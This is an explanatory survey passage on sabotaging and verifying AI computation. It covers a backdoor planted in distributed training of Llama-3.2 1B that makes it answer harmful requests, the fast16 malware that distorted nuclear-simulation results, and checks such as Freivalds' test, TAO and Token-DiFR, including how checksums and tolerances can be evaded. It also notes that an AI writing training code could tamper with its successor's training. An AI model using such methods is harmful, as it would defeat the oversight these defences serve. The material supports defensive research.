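The experiment trained Llama-3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, split into four stages, on conversations about finance. With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for a model trained without an attack. The loss on held-out finance data hardly changed, so the other participants would have seen a normal run. An earlier attack on this kind of training flipped the signs of activations and sent noise instead of gradients, which is much easier to notice because it visibly worsens the loss.

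Adding the change gradually also let the backdoor survive further safety training, after which the trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When Blagoev and colleagues added the whole change at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor.

Blagoev and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack works whatever the model is learning, but their experiments cover one model and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also has to know the original model, which is public in a project like this, and the layers that the stage will contain. The paper leaves defences to future work. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes checking the activations and gradients that pass between stages. This might not catch a stage whose weights change slowly, because its outputs would change slowly too.

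In some projects, the participants exchange text instead of numbers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied a form of reinforcement learning in which models learn from each other's scored answers. Within 20 rounds, malicious answers from one participant affected more than 60% of the honest models' output. Checking the size of updates would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker sent only text.

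### The cost of checking a large run

These experiments are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Baruch and colleagues used networks with at most about a million weights, and the image networks in the sabotage tests have about 11 million to 138 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, and today's largest training runs use far more computation than GPT-3's did. Nobody can tell from these tests whether the same noise would lower a frontier model's score by three points, a tenth of a point or not at all.

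The surest way to detect a small loss in performance is to train the model again on software and machines that the developer trusts. *SENTINEL* cites a cost of $4 million for training GPT-3 once at Amazon's cloud prices. One comparison run would double that cost, and the result might be inconclusive. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sabotage lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, but clean runs also varied by 0.5 points. Detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence takes about eight clean runs and eight suspect ones. For a model like GPT-3, the 15 extra runs would cost $60 million.

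This can be done with less computation. Using the same random seed for the clean run and the suspect one removes much of the variation. For ResNet-50, the loss then varied by only about 0.2 points from seed to seed, so a few pairs of runs could be enough. Developers also save copies of the weights during training. The sabotage began between 53% and 87% of the way through, so repeating only the second half on trusted software, starting from a saved copy, would have covered all nine cases with half the computation. An attacker could start earlier to avoid this, but there would then be more training left to repair the damage.

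Repeating a random sample of training steps would take even less computation, but the developer would then have to tell deliberate noise from rounding differences between machines.

### Is sabotage a neglected threat?

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that governments and companies give too little attention to tampering with AI models. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their services running, and the theft of model weights has received at least some study. The report says that no comparable work sets out who might tamper with a model, how, and what level of protection is enough. It recommends that US intelligence agencies test AI developers' security and that NIST write voluntary standards. It also recommends new government research programmes and a centre where developers and security agencies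 can share information about threats.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They worry far more about subversion. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with ordinary performance tests, and unlikely for now because AI is not yet central to weapons development. They expect AI to become central, and consider sabotage by states plausible once it does. They also list AI systems among the possible attackers, since a model that helps write training code could tamper with its successor's training, though they doubted that models at the time could do this.

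Banerjee and Aarne's confidence about detection is more justified for some attacks than for others. They point out that random changes to a model's weights cause a sharp rise in the loss, which stands out against the developer's records. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiments, the noise enters through the gradients and causes a slow drift, so there may be no sharp rise. Banerjee and Aarne call attacks on training infrastructure "quite plausible" but leave them out of their report.

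There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would sabotage a frontier model this way. The attacker needs code running undetected inside the developer's training software for weeks. Someone with that access could instead copy the weights or plant a backdoor, and either would usually be more useful to them than making a rival's model slightly worse. Baruch and colleagues similarly argue that attacks that only stop a model from learning bring the attacker no lasting benefit and alert the victim. Sabotage too small to notice wouldn't alert the victim, but the damage may also be too small to matter to the attacker.

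## Has anyone sabotaged calculations this way outside the laboratory?

There is one well-documented case, but the target was engineering software, not AI. SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) described malware designed to make certain simulation programs calculate wrong results. Its main components date from 2005.

### How fast16 altered a program

The malware has two main parts. A carrier installs it and copies it to other computers. A driver, which runs inside the operating system, changes programs on their way from the disk into memory:

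1. The driver loads when the computer starts and becomes active once the Windows desktop opens.
2. Whenever the computer reads a program file, the driver looks for a text label that Intel's compiler often left in programs.
3. If it finds the label, it compares the program's instructions with 101 rules, each of which describes a short pattern of bytes.
4. Where a pattern matches, it records an address or changes the instructions in memory. The file on the disk stays the same.

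Most of the changes only redirect the program from one instruction to another. One inserted block is much longer and uses floating-point arithmetic to rescale values in three of the program's internal arrays. Like the attacks on compiled models described earlier, fast16 changes the instructions rather than the data they work on. It doesn't need a hardware fault, because a driver already has permission to change memory.

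SentinelOne's researchers looked for the intended targets by running the rules on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models water.

### What the inserted routine did

A few days later, a security researcher's blog reconstructed the routine in Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*. The routine first waits until one value in the simulation has passed five times a reference value. It then uses the highest value of another quantity so far to set a start point and an end point, which it keeps for the rest of the run. After that, it multiplies the program's results by a number that depends on the current value, x:

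- Below the start point, the multiplier is 1, so the result passes through unchanged.
- Between the two points, the multiplier falls along a straight line. If f is its final value, it equals 1 − (1 − f) × (x − start) / (end − start).
- Above the end point, the multiplier stays at f, which caps the reduction.

For example, with a start point of 30, an end point of 60 and f = 0.01, a result at x = 45 shrinks to 50.5% of its true value. The routine has settings for both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

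Reversemode did not know what x stood for, but published the settings in case somebody recognised them. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, recognised one of them, 19.0, as the density of solid uranium at normal pressure in grams per cubic centimetre.

### What Symantec found

In May, the security company Symantec confirmed two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and a similar program called AUTODYN. According to Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), the malware interferes with an LS-DYNA simulation only if three conditions hold:

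1. The simulation uses one of three equations of state for high explosives. (An equation of state is a formula that gives a material's pressure from quantities such as its density.)
2. Some quantity in the simulation has reached five times its initial value.
3. The density of the material has reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

Symantec says uranium can reach that density only when shock-compressed in a nuclear implosion device. An engineer simulating a car crash would therefore have got correct results, much as a network with a backdoor passes an ordinary accuracy test.

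Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026) interprets the second condition slightly differently, as a search for a material more than five times as dense as the explosive. If the explosive's density is 1.8 g/cm³, the limit is 9, which excludes steel at about 7.9 but not uranium at 19. Under either interpretation, the malware ignores nearly all ordinary uses of the software.

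Once all the conditions hold, fast16 lowers three stress values that represent the pressure in the uranium. The table shows the settings Symantec reported for the two programs. The last two columns give the results of the straight-line formula at densities of 31 and 33, the ends of the range Albright considers likely for an early Iranian design.

| Program | End density | Final share of true value | Share at density 31 | Share at density 33 |
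|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 94.7% | 84.1% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 91.0% | 73.0% |

Another set of rules targets an unidentified program. These rules reduce the program's output to 10% of its normal value when an input is between 30 and 65. That range suggests, but doesn't prove, that the program runs the same kind of simulation.

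### Small errors or false readings?

SentinelOne's researchers, who had not yet identified the targets, wrote that "small but systematic errors" could slow research or make engineered systems fail. The Chinese security company Antiy responded to their report with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which said that the changes often appeared only after the fifth or sixth significant digit. Symantec reported settings far larger than that.

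In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, two Symantec researchers describe the attack as replacing true data with false data. As the simulated core neared the start of a nuclear chain reaction, engineers saw a falsely low pressure. They might conclude that a working design had failed and waste months trying to fix it. Albright told Zero Day that a reduction of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. But by the formula above, the reduction passes 5% just beyond the starting density, at a density between 30.6 and 32.6, depending on the settings.

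When Symantec's researchers simulated compression to a density of 33, however, the altered program showed more compression than it should have, which could make a design look better. This happened because the simulation uses the pressure at each moment to calculate the next moment. For comparison, a spring that pushes back with 2 newtons per centimetre balances a force of 10 newtons when it is compressed by 5 centimetres. If a program counts only 90% of the spring's push, it reports too little force at any given length, and the spring is compressed by about 5.6 centimetres before the forces balance.

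The test also suggests that fast16 did more than change the numbers shown on a graph, because that alone would not have changed the compression. Symantec's report does not establish whether engineers saw a false failure, a false success or results that made no sense. It says an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed one quantity without adjusting the others that depend on it.

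Some indirect evidence suggests that the engineers noticed something. The rules cover up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the new version for their strange results and gone back to the old one, which the attackers then targeted too. But the order of the rules is the only evidence for this.

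### Why it spread across a site

An engineer who distrusts a result can run the same simulation on another computer. If only one of the computers had fast16, the two results would clearly disagree, because fast16 lowers the pressure by several per cent, while rounding in FP32 changes a single result by at most about 0.000006%.

The carrier copied the malware to other Windows computers on the same network through shared folders with weak or default passwords. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second infected computer would then get the same wrong answer, and might take the agreement as confirmation. SentinelOne's researchers think this is the likely reason the malware was made to spread, even though spreading increases the risk of discovery.

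The attackers also limited the carrier's spread. It copied itself only to local network addresses and normally did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products. Running the same calculation on a separate network, or in a simulation program for which fast16 had no rules, could still have exposed the error.

Some of the checks that catch faulty hardware in AI training would have the same weakness. Repeating a suspicious calculation on the same GPU, as ByteDance's system does, would not expose altered software, because the software makes the same error every time. Comparing GPUs with each other would not help either if they all ran the altered software.

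### Who made it, and against whom?

The strongest evidence about who made fast16 comes from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in 2017 by a group called the Shadow Brokers. One tool included a list of driver names to help the agency's hackers identify other software on a computer and decide what to do about it. The entry for fast16 was "nothing to see here", with an instruction to carry on. A file path inside the carrier contains the same name, which links the carrier to the driver.

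This shows that the NSA knew about the driver and wanted its staff to leave it alone. That fits a tool made by the United States or an ally, but doesn't show which of them wrote it. SentinelOne also found version labels in a style that was used on Unix systems in the 1970s and 1980s and is rare in Windows software from 2005. The labels suggest that the programmers had a background in older, high-security systems, but many organisations employed such people.

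Antiy accepts that the United States was responsible and praises the technical work. It has two main objections to SentinelOne's report:

- The report says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Antiy points out that 2010 is when researchers discovered Stuxnet, not when the attackers first used it.
- Antiy considers the publication "psychological warfare" because it came at a time of high tension between the United States and Iran. It also argues that SentinelOne benefits from US government contracts.

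Antiy is right about the dates. According to Zero Day, the attackers registered internet domains for Stuxnet in November 2005, about ten weeks after the fast16 carrier was compiled, and an agent installed Stuxnet in Iran in 2007. The two projects overlapped, though The Hacker News (2026) is fair in calling fast16 a "pre-Stuxnet" tool.

The evidence for the second objection is circumstantial. A company can profit from a report even if no government chose when to publish it. The timing could also be explained by how long the analysis took. One of SentinelOne's researchers found the sample in 2019 but couldn't work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it.

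The case for Iran as the target rests on what fast16 looks for and when it was written. According to Albright, academic publications show that people in Iran used both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which carries his institute's analysis, calls Iran a "credible target". Zero Day says that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, but in the same article Albright says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

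Intelligence agencies also disagreed about whether Iran still had a weapons programme to sabotage in 2005. A US assessment in 2007 concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had started again in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulations. SentinelOne mentions public reports of Iranian modelling, but those reports contain little information about 2005. For example, the report by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) based its concerns about Iran's compliance with the later nuclear agreement on recent scientific studies.

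The published analyses don't identify an infected computer in any country, or a simulation that fast16 definitely altered. The Reversemode blog suggests one candidate, a video of a simulated implosion that Israel's prime minister presented in 2018 as Iranian. Its author measured the core in the video and calculated that its density rose by a factor of about 2.5, to around 47. That density seems too high for an early design, and 47 is one of the end densities in fast16's settings.

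That match is weak evidence. A sphere's density depends on the cube of its radius, so a 3% error in measuring the final radius would put the density anywhere from about 43 to 52. The end density also determines only how quickly the pressure reduction grows, so there is no reason for a simulation to stop there. The author says he is not qualified to decide whether the video shows sabotage or ordinary physics.

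### How a simulation differs from a neural network

A simulation of this kind calculates a pressure for each small piece of material and uses it to work out what happens next. It has little redundancy to compensate for a wrong value. Neural network training tolerates most random errors, but it may not tolerate errors that are always in the same direction, like fast16's.

Energy and momentum have to balance in a simulation, which provides a built-in check. Reversemode notes that lowering the pressure upsets that balance. Neural networks lack this check because no equivalent law applies to their activations.

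Randomness makes sabotage easier to hide in AI training. A simulation run with the same inputs should give almost the same result on any healthy computer, so fast16 had to infect other computers to keep a rerun from exposing the errors. Training runs with different random seeds already give different results, and this variation can hide a performance loss as small as those caused by gradient noise.

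Errors are also harder to notice when nobody knows the right answer. The pressure in compressed uranium has a correct value, but Reversemode found little public data for densities above 30, and countries with nuclear weapons keep their own measurements secret. A country that couldn't carry out a nuclear test had to trust its simulations. Fast16 starts to interfere at almost exactly the point where its victims would have had no more data to check their results against.

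AI developers can detect crude tampering more easily, because they can test a finished model on thousands of questions with known answers. A model whose outputs were 10% of their proper size would probably fail at once, unless the error shrank its scores for all possible answers equally, which would leave the top answer unchanged. However, such a test can't show how well the model would have done without sabotage.

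Attackers face that uncertainty too. Those who wrote fast16 could use physics to predict how a lower pressure would change the simulation. No comparable theory exists for predicting how a given amount of noise would change a frontier model's abilities, so an attack might have no useful effect or cause obvious damage.

### Has it happened to an AI system?

The research on neural networks described earlier contains no confirmed case of anyone sabotaging a deployed AI system with small numerical errors. The attacks were experiments, and the wrong results that ByteDance confirmed in its training jobs came from faulty hardware. In 2025, TechSpot knew of nobody exploiting GPUHammer. But most of these researchers were studying which attacks are possible, not searching for past incidents, so their work doesn't show that such sabotage has never happened.

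The history of fast16 is another reason for caution. Zero Day reports that somebody uploaded a sample in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. When SentinelOne published its analysis more than eight years later, only one of those programs classified the carrier as malicious, and with limited confidence. Symantec's researchers say they do not know whether a modern version exists.

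## How can a wrong computation be told from an honest one?

Two honest machines running the same model often get different results because of rounding, and the difference can change the text a language model writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times, always picking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs.

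In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) multiplied random matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in FP32 on an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300X, and compared the results with a more precise 64-bit calculation. The entries of the product are typically around 128 in size. Neither chip was faulty, but both were off by about 0.0002 on average and by up to 0.005.

A checker that compares results from two machines must either make both do identical arithmetic or allow a tolerance for rounding differences, which leaves room for cheating. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats a change within the tolerance as rounding noise and doesn't count it as a detectable attack.

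How well a threshold can separate attacks from honest differences between devices depends on the number format. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) compared those honest differences with the smallest changes an attacker needed. In FP32, the honest differences were orders of magnitude smaller, so a threshold could work. In BF16, the two ranges met or overlapped, so almost any threshold would either miss attacks or wrongly flag honest providers.

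### Forcing identical arithmetic

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that gives exactly the same result on different GPUs. A matrix product consists of many separate sums. RepOps lets the GPU compute different sums at the same time, but always adds the terms within each sum in the same order.

This slows the GPU down by widely varying amounts. Running a Llama model with a billion weights took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, an older, smaller card. Training it took 67% and 374% longer. For an 8-billion-weight Llama on a larger A100, the increase was 98%. RepOps supports only FP32 and models that fit on one GPU, so it doesn't yet work for the largest models.

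Forcing identical results is easier if the checker has the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. The main remaining problem, which Thinking Machines identified, is that the order of additions depends on the server's load. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted routines that remove this dependence. *LLM-42* lets the server generate tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order and rolls back the output if they differ. Operators can limit this extra work to requests that need it, such as audits.

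### Recomputing on another machine

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation on independent hardware. For a language model, it works like this:

1. The provider returns its text.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished text into another copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues note that a GPU often gets through text three to five times faster this way than by generating it.
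3. The checker compares the results and accepts differences no larger than those between honest machines.

Checking only a random sample takes less computation than checking every answer. Suppose the checker repeats 5% of requests and the provider can't predict which. If the provider corrupts 100 answers, there is a 99.4% chance that the checker repeats at least one of them. If the provider corrupts a single important answer, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a company that routinely takes shortcuts than an attacker with one target.

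### Checksums through a matrix product

ByteDance's check on matrix products, described earlier, compares two ways of adding up the outputs. Checksums for both rows and columns can also locate an error. Take two small matrices:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of A add up to (4, 6). Multiplying these totals by B gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72), which must equal the column totals of C. They do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. In the same way, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these totals gives 41 and 93, the row totals of C.

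Suppose a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22. The second column now adds up to 73 and the first row to 42. Each total is 1 too high, so the error is in the first row and second column, and subtracting 1 repairs it. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes how to locate an error from the rows alone. The method gives each row a second total, which counts the number in the first column once and the number in the second column twice. In the example, the first row's second total is off by 2 and its ordinary total by 1. Dividing 2 by 1 gives 2, the number of the faulty column.

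Because of rounding, the totals rarely match exactly, so the checker needs a threshold. Ma and colleagues explain that the textbook formula for this threshold fails in BF16 because it assumes that the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the format's rounding unit, is well below 1. For 4,096 terms in BF16, the product is 32. ByteDance's system avoids the problem by checking the GPU's internal FP32 sums.

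Checksums also take time. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that they need extra memory accesses, and memory access is already the bottleneck when language models generate text. It proposes protecting only the most sensitive calculations.

The main weakness of checksums is that an attacker who knows how they work can evade them. If the attacker changes the rows of C to (20, 21) and (42, 51), every entry is wrong, but the row totals are still 41 and 93 and the column totals are still 62 and 72.

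### Freivalds' test

Freivalds' test prevents this by using random totals that the attacker can't predict. The checker already has A, B and the claimed product C:

1. Choose a vector r at random, with each entry 0 or 1.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

The table applies the test to the tampered matrix above.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
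|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 42) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Missed |

The test catches this error half the time, and in exact arithmetic it catches any wrong product at least half the time. If the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong, changing r's entry j from 0 to 1 while keeping the other entries fixed changes the discrepancy in row i by the size of the error, so the discrepancy can't be zero for both values. Each new random vector therefore at least halves the chance of missing a wrong product, and after 20 trials that chance is below one in a million.

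Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, while one trial of the test takes about 3n². Veit measured ten trials on an H100. For matrices with 32,768 rows, they added 0.48% to the time of an FP32 multiplication and 2.69% to that of a BF16 one. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the FP32 test took almost twice as long as the multiplication.

Because of rounding, this test also needs a threshold, and its guarantee applies only to errors above that threshold. Veit changed single entries by different amounts, using 20 random vectors each time. The test caught none of the changes of half the threshold or less, roughly half to four-fifths of those exactly at the threshold, and all of those at least 1.5 times the threshold. The results were similar on all three chips tested. More trials would not help the test catch changes well below the threshold.

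Checking a single matrix-vector product this way takes as much work as computing it, as *Maverick* (2026) explains. Models usually compute such products when they write one token at a time for one user. *Slalom* (2018) reduces the work by relying on the fact that a finished model's weights don't change. The checker chooses a secret vector s and multiplies it by the weight matrix W once, in advance. For each later input x with claimed output y = Wx, the checker only has to compare (sW)x with s·y. With 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million.

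### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Arun and colleagues combine RepOps with a protocol for settling disagreements. A customer gives the same job, such as a training run, to two providers. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. Each provider has saved hashes of the model's state at intervals, for example 100 over the whole run. The referee finds the first hash on which they disagree.
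2. The providers rerun only the stretch before that hash, with 100 new hashes inside it, and repeat. In a run of a million steps, three rounds are enough to find the first disputed step.
3. Each provider sends a hash for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first that differs.
4. The providers agree on everything up to that point, so the referee recomputes that one operation.

If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or which weights it uses, the referee can check the published model without calculating anything.

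With 20 hashes per round, the providers rerun less than 6% of the job. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. But two providers have to do the whole job, and RepOps slows it down. The protocol guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute, and if they return different wrong results, the referee accepts one of them.

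### TAO: disputes with a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar protocol for providers who use different GPUs and ordinary software. Their honest results don't match exactly, so the protocol limits the error allowed in each operation. It sets these limits in two ways.

The first is a formula based on the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In FP32, one addition changes its result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. A sum of n numbers can therefore be wrong by at most about

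(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes)

This assumes that every rounding error goes the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and with 99.93% confidence the total stays below about

4 × √(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes)

For 4,096 numbers, the second limit is 16 times smaller than the first.

The second way is to measure the differences between honest runs. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and compared the results of every operation for each pair of GPUs. They recorded the size of the differences at various percentiles, such as the 50th and 99th, and set each limit at three times the largest value found. An attacker can't evade these limits by hiding one large error among thousands of correct values, or by making a moderate error in all of them. In language models, honest differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than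 the formulas allow.

When a provider returns a result, anybody can rerun the model and challenge the result. If someone does, the provider splits the model into parts and the challenger picks the first part whose output exceeds the limits. They repeat this until one operation is left. If that operation's output breaks the formula's limit, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the output meets the stricter measured limits.

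Yao and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do within the limits. Their simulated attacker knew the model and the limits. It used projected gradient descent to add small errors to the activations, trying to make the model output a particular wrong label or token. The table shows how often this worked.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, all errors in one direction | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
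| Formula, independent errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 1,250 attempts per model succeeded under the measured limits, which is solid evidence for the attack tested. But that attack was hard because most targets scored far below the top token. The researchers sorted the possible tokens by how far they scored below the top one, divided them into five groups and drew one target at random from each. For Qwen3-8B, their figures imply that even the targets in the closest group were about 18 points behind on average. Under the measured limits, the attacker narrowed the gap by about 2 points.

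A gap of 2 points is common when a model writes freely, because it makes the second token only about a seventh as likely as the first. The results suggest that an attacker could often replace the top token with a close second without exceeding any limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that tolerated differences can change which token is chosen, and suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for breaking near-ties. The rule would stop an attacker only if it covered every gap the attacker can close.

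The fixed software settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. That figure excludes the work of the challenger, who must run the whole model to notice an error and then do up to 1.24 times that much work again to narrow the dispute. TAO raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. These tests all used FP32, and the overlap that *Trusting What You Cannot See* found in BF16 makes it doubtful that equally safe limits exist for that format. New GPUs or software can also push honest results outside the limits until someone remeasures the limits.

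TAO relies on penalties because nobody checks every result. If 5% of cheating is caught, the fine has to be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. Yao and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are also unprofitable, because the computation needed to find the right errors costs more than the job earns. *Trusting What You Cannot See* adds that a provider rarely has time for such a search before the customer expects an answer. Neither argument covers an attacker who has another motive and knows the request in advance, such as one who wants a particular report to reach a false conclusion.

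### Can permitted errors add up?

Suppose a model approves or refuses a request after 100 operations, each of which adds something to the score for approval. The score for refusal is 0.05 higher. Honest machines typically differ by 0.0003 at each operation, and the checker allows a difference of up to 0.001.

Honest differences have random signs, so after 100 operations they typically add up to 0.0003 × √100 = 0.003, and the model still refuses. An attacker instead adds 0.0009 to each operation, always in the direction of approval. Each error is within the operation's limit, but together they total 0.09, and the model approves.

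Whether this works in a real network depends on what later operations do to earlier errors.

| Effect of each operation on earlier errors | Total error | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 2% | 0.039 | Refuse |
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.09 | Approve |
| Enlarges them by 2% | 0.28 | Approve |

Permitted errors can therefore change a model's answer if its lead over the runner-up is small enough. Yao and colleagues found that numerical differences between honest computations didn't grow steadily with depth in the three models they tested. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but not about an attacker, who can choose the direction of each error.

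A checker can reduce the danger by also setting a limit on differences in the final scores. In the example, honest machines would agree on the lead to within about 0.01, so an error of 0.09 would stand out. But a dispute protocol could not assign blame, because every operation would be within its own limit. The customer would have to treat an unexplained difference in the final scores as a failure in itself.

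### Checking a language model provider

Customers have practical reasons to check providers. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's tool use only 61% to 72% of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that made answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, removes most of the randomness from the comparison. To choose a token, serving software often adds random noise to every score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When they don't match, the checker measures

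gap = (score + noise of the checker's token) − (score + noise of the provider's token)

If the checker's totals are 7.5 for "large" and 7.4 for "big", and the provider returned "big", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A gap of 5 would be suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

A few hundred tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether the provider had secretly reduced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B to 4 bits. Detecting 8-bit storage of the attention data for earlier tokens, a smaller saving, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from different GPUs, and its basic version could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

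Averages over thousands of tokens reveal a change that affects every answer, but they don't reveal a single altered word. Up to ten tokens in an honest 500-token answer may differ from the checker's, and an attacker who swaps one token for another that scored almost as high adds only one more difference.

Token-DiFR can detect changes that tests based only on the statistics of the text miss. In one experiment, a provider using 4-bit weights adjusted the temperature until its text was, on average, as predictable as it should be. This defeated a test based on predictability but not Token-DiFR.

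Providers can also send fingerprints, which are short summaries of the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues used them to detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But a fingerprint proves only that the right model processed the text. A provider could generate the text some other way, then run it through the right model to produce a valid fingerprint.

All of these checks require the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), these customers can only compare a service's answers with its past ones. A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove to them that a calculation is right without revealing the weights. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model.

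*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation, with a tolerance for rounding. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 7.5 minutes on a GPU. The proof that this version reveals nothing about the weights is still incomplete. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider who has done the full computation.

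| Check | What the checker needs | Reported detection | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text, from *From Models to Services* | Weights | A median of 77.4% of the time, with about ten samples per prompt | None |
| Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues | Weights and random seed | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | None |
| Fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues | Weights and fingerprints | 4-bit weights within 2 tokens | Usually a few bytes per token or less |
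| Sampled proof, Song | Published commitment and proof | Half or more of the work wrong | Minutes of GPU time for a very small model |

### If the checker's machine is compromised

An attacker who controls the machine that decides whether a computation is correct can make it accept any result. Detection methods differ in how much of the equipment has to be trustworthy.

Recomputing a result on a second machine won't reveal an error if that machine runs the same altered software, which is how fast16 could make two computers give the same wrong answer. Checksums also fail if the attacker controls the software that computes and compares them.

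Freivalds' test works even if an attacker controls the entire main computer, as long as a small trusted device chooses the random vector, keeps it secret and makes the comparison. *Slalom* does this inside a protected area of the processor. If the attacker learns the vector in advance, the test becomes as weak as a checksum. With r = (1, 1), for example, the tampered matrix above always passes.

A dispute protocol needs one honest provider and an honest referee, whose task is small enough for several people to repeat on their own machines. TAO's committee needs an honest majority. Anyone can recheck a zero-knowledge proof later on a clean machine, so a compromised checker misleads only the people who rely on it.

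None of these methods would detect a backdoor already in the published weights, because they only test whether the provider ran the model correctly.

Using very different machines makes it less likely that one attacker controls them all, but their honest results also differ more, so the tolerance must be larger. RepOps avoids this by giving identical results on different GPUs. But every machine then depends on the same library, and a tampered copy installed on all of them would produce the same wrong result. Two teams could instead write separate programs that follow the same published order of additions. The programs' results should match exactly, and an attacker would have to compromise both.
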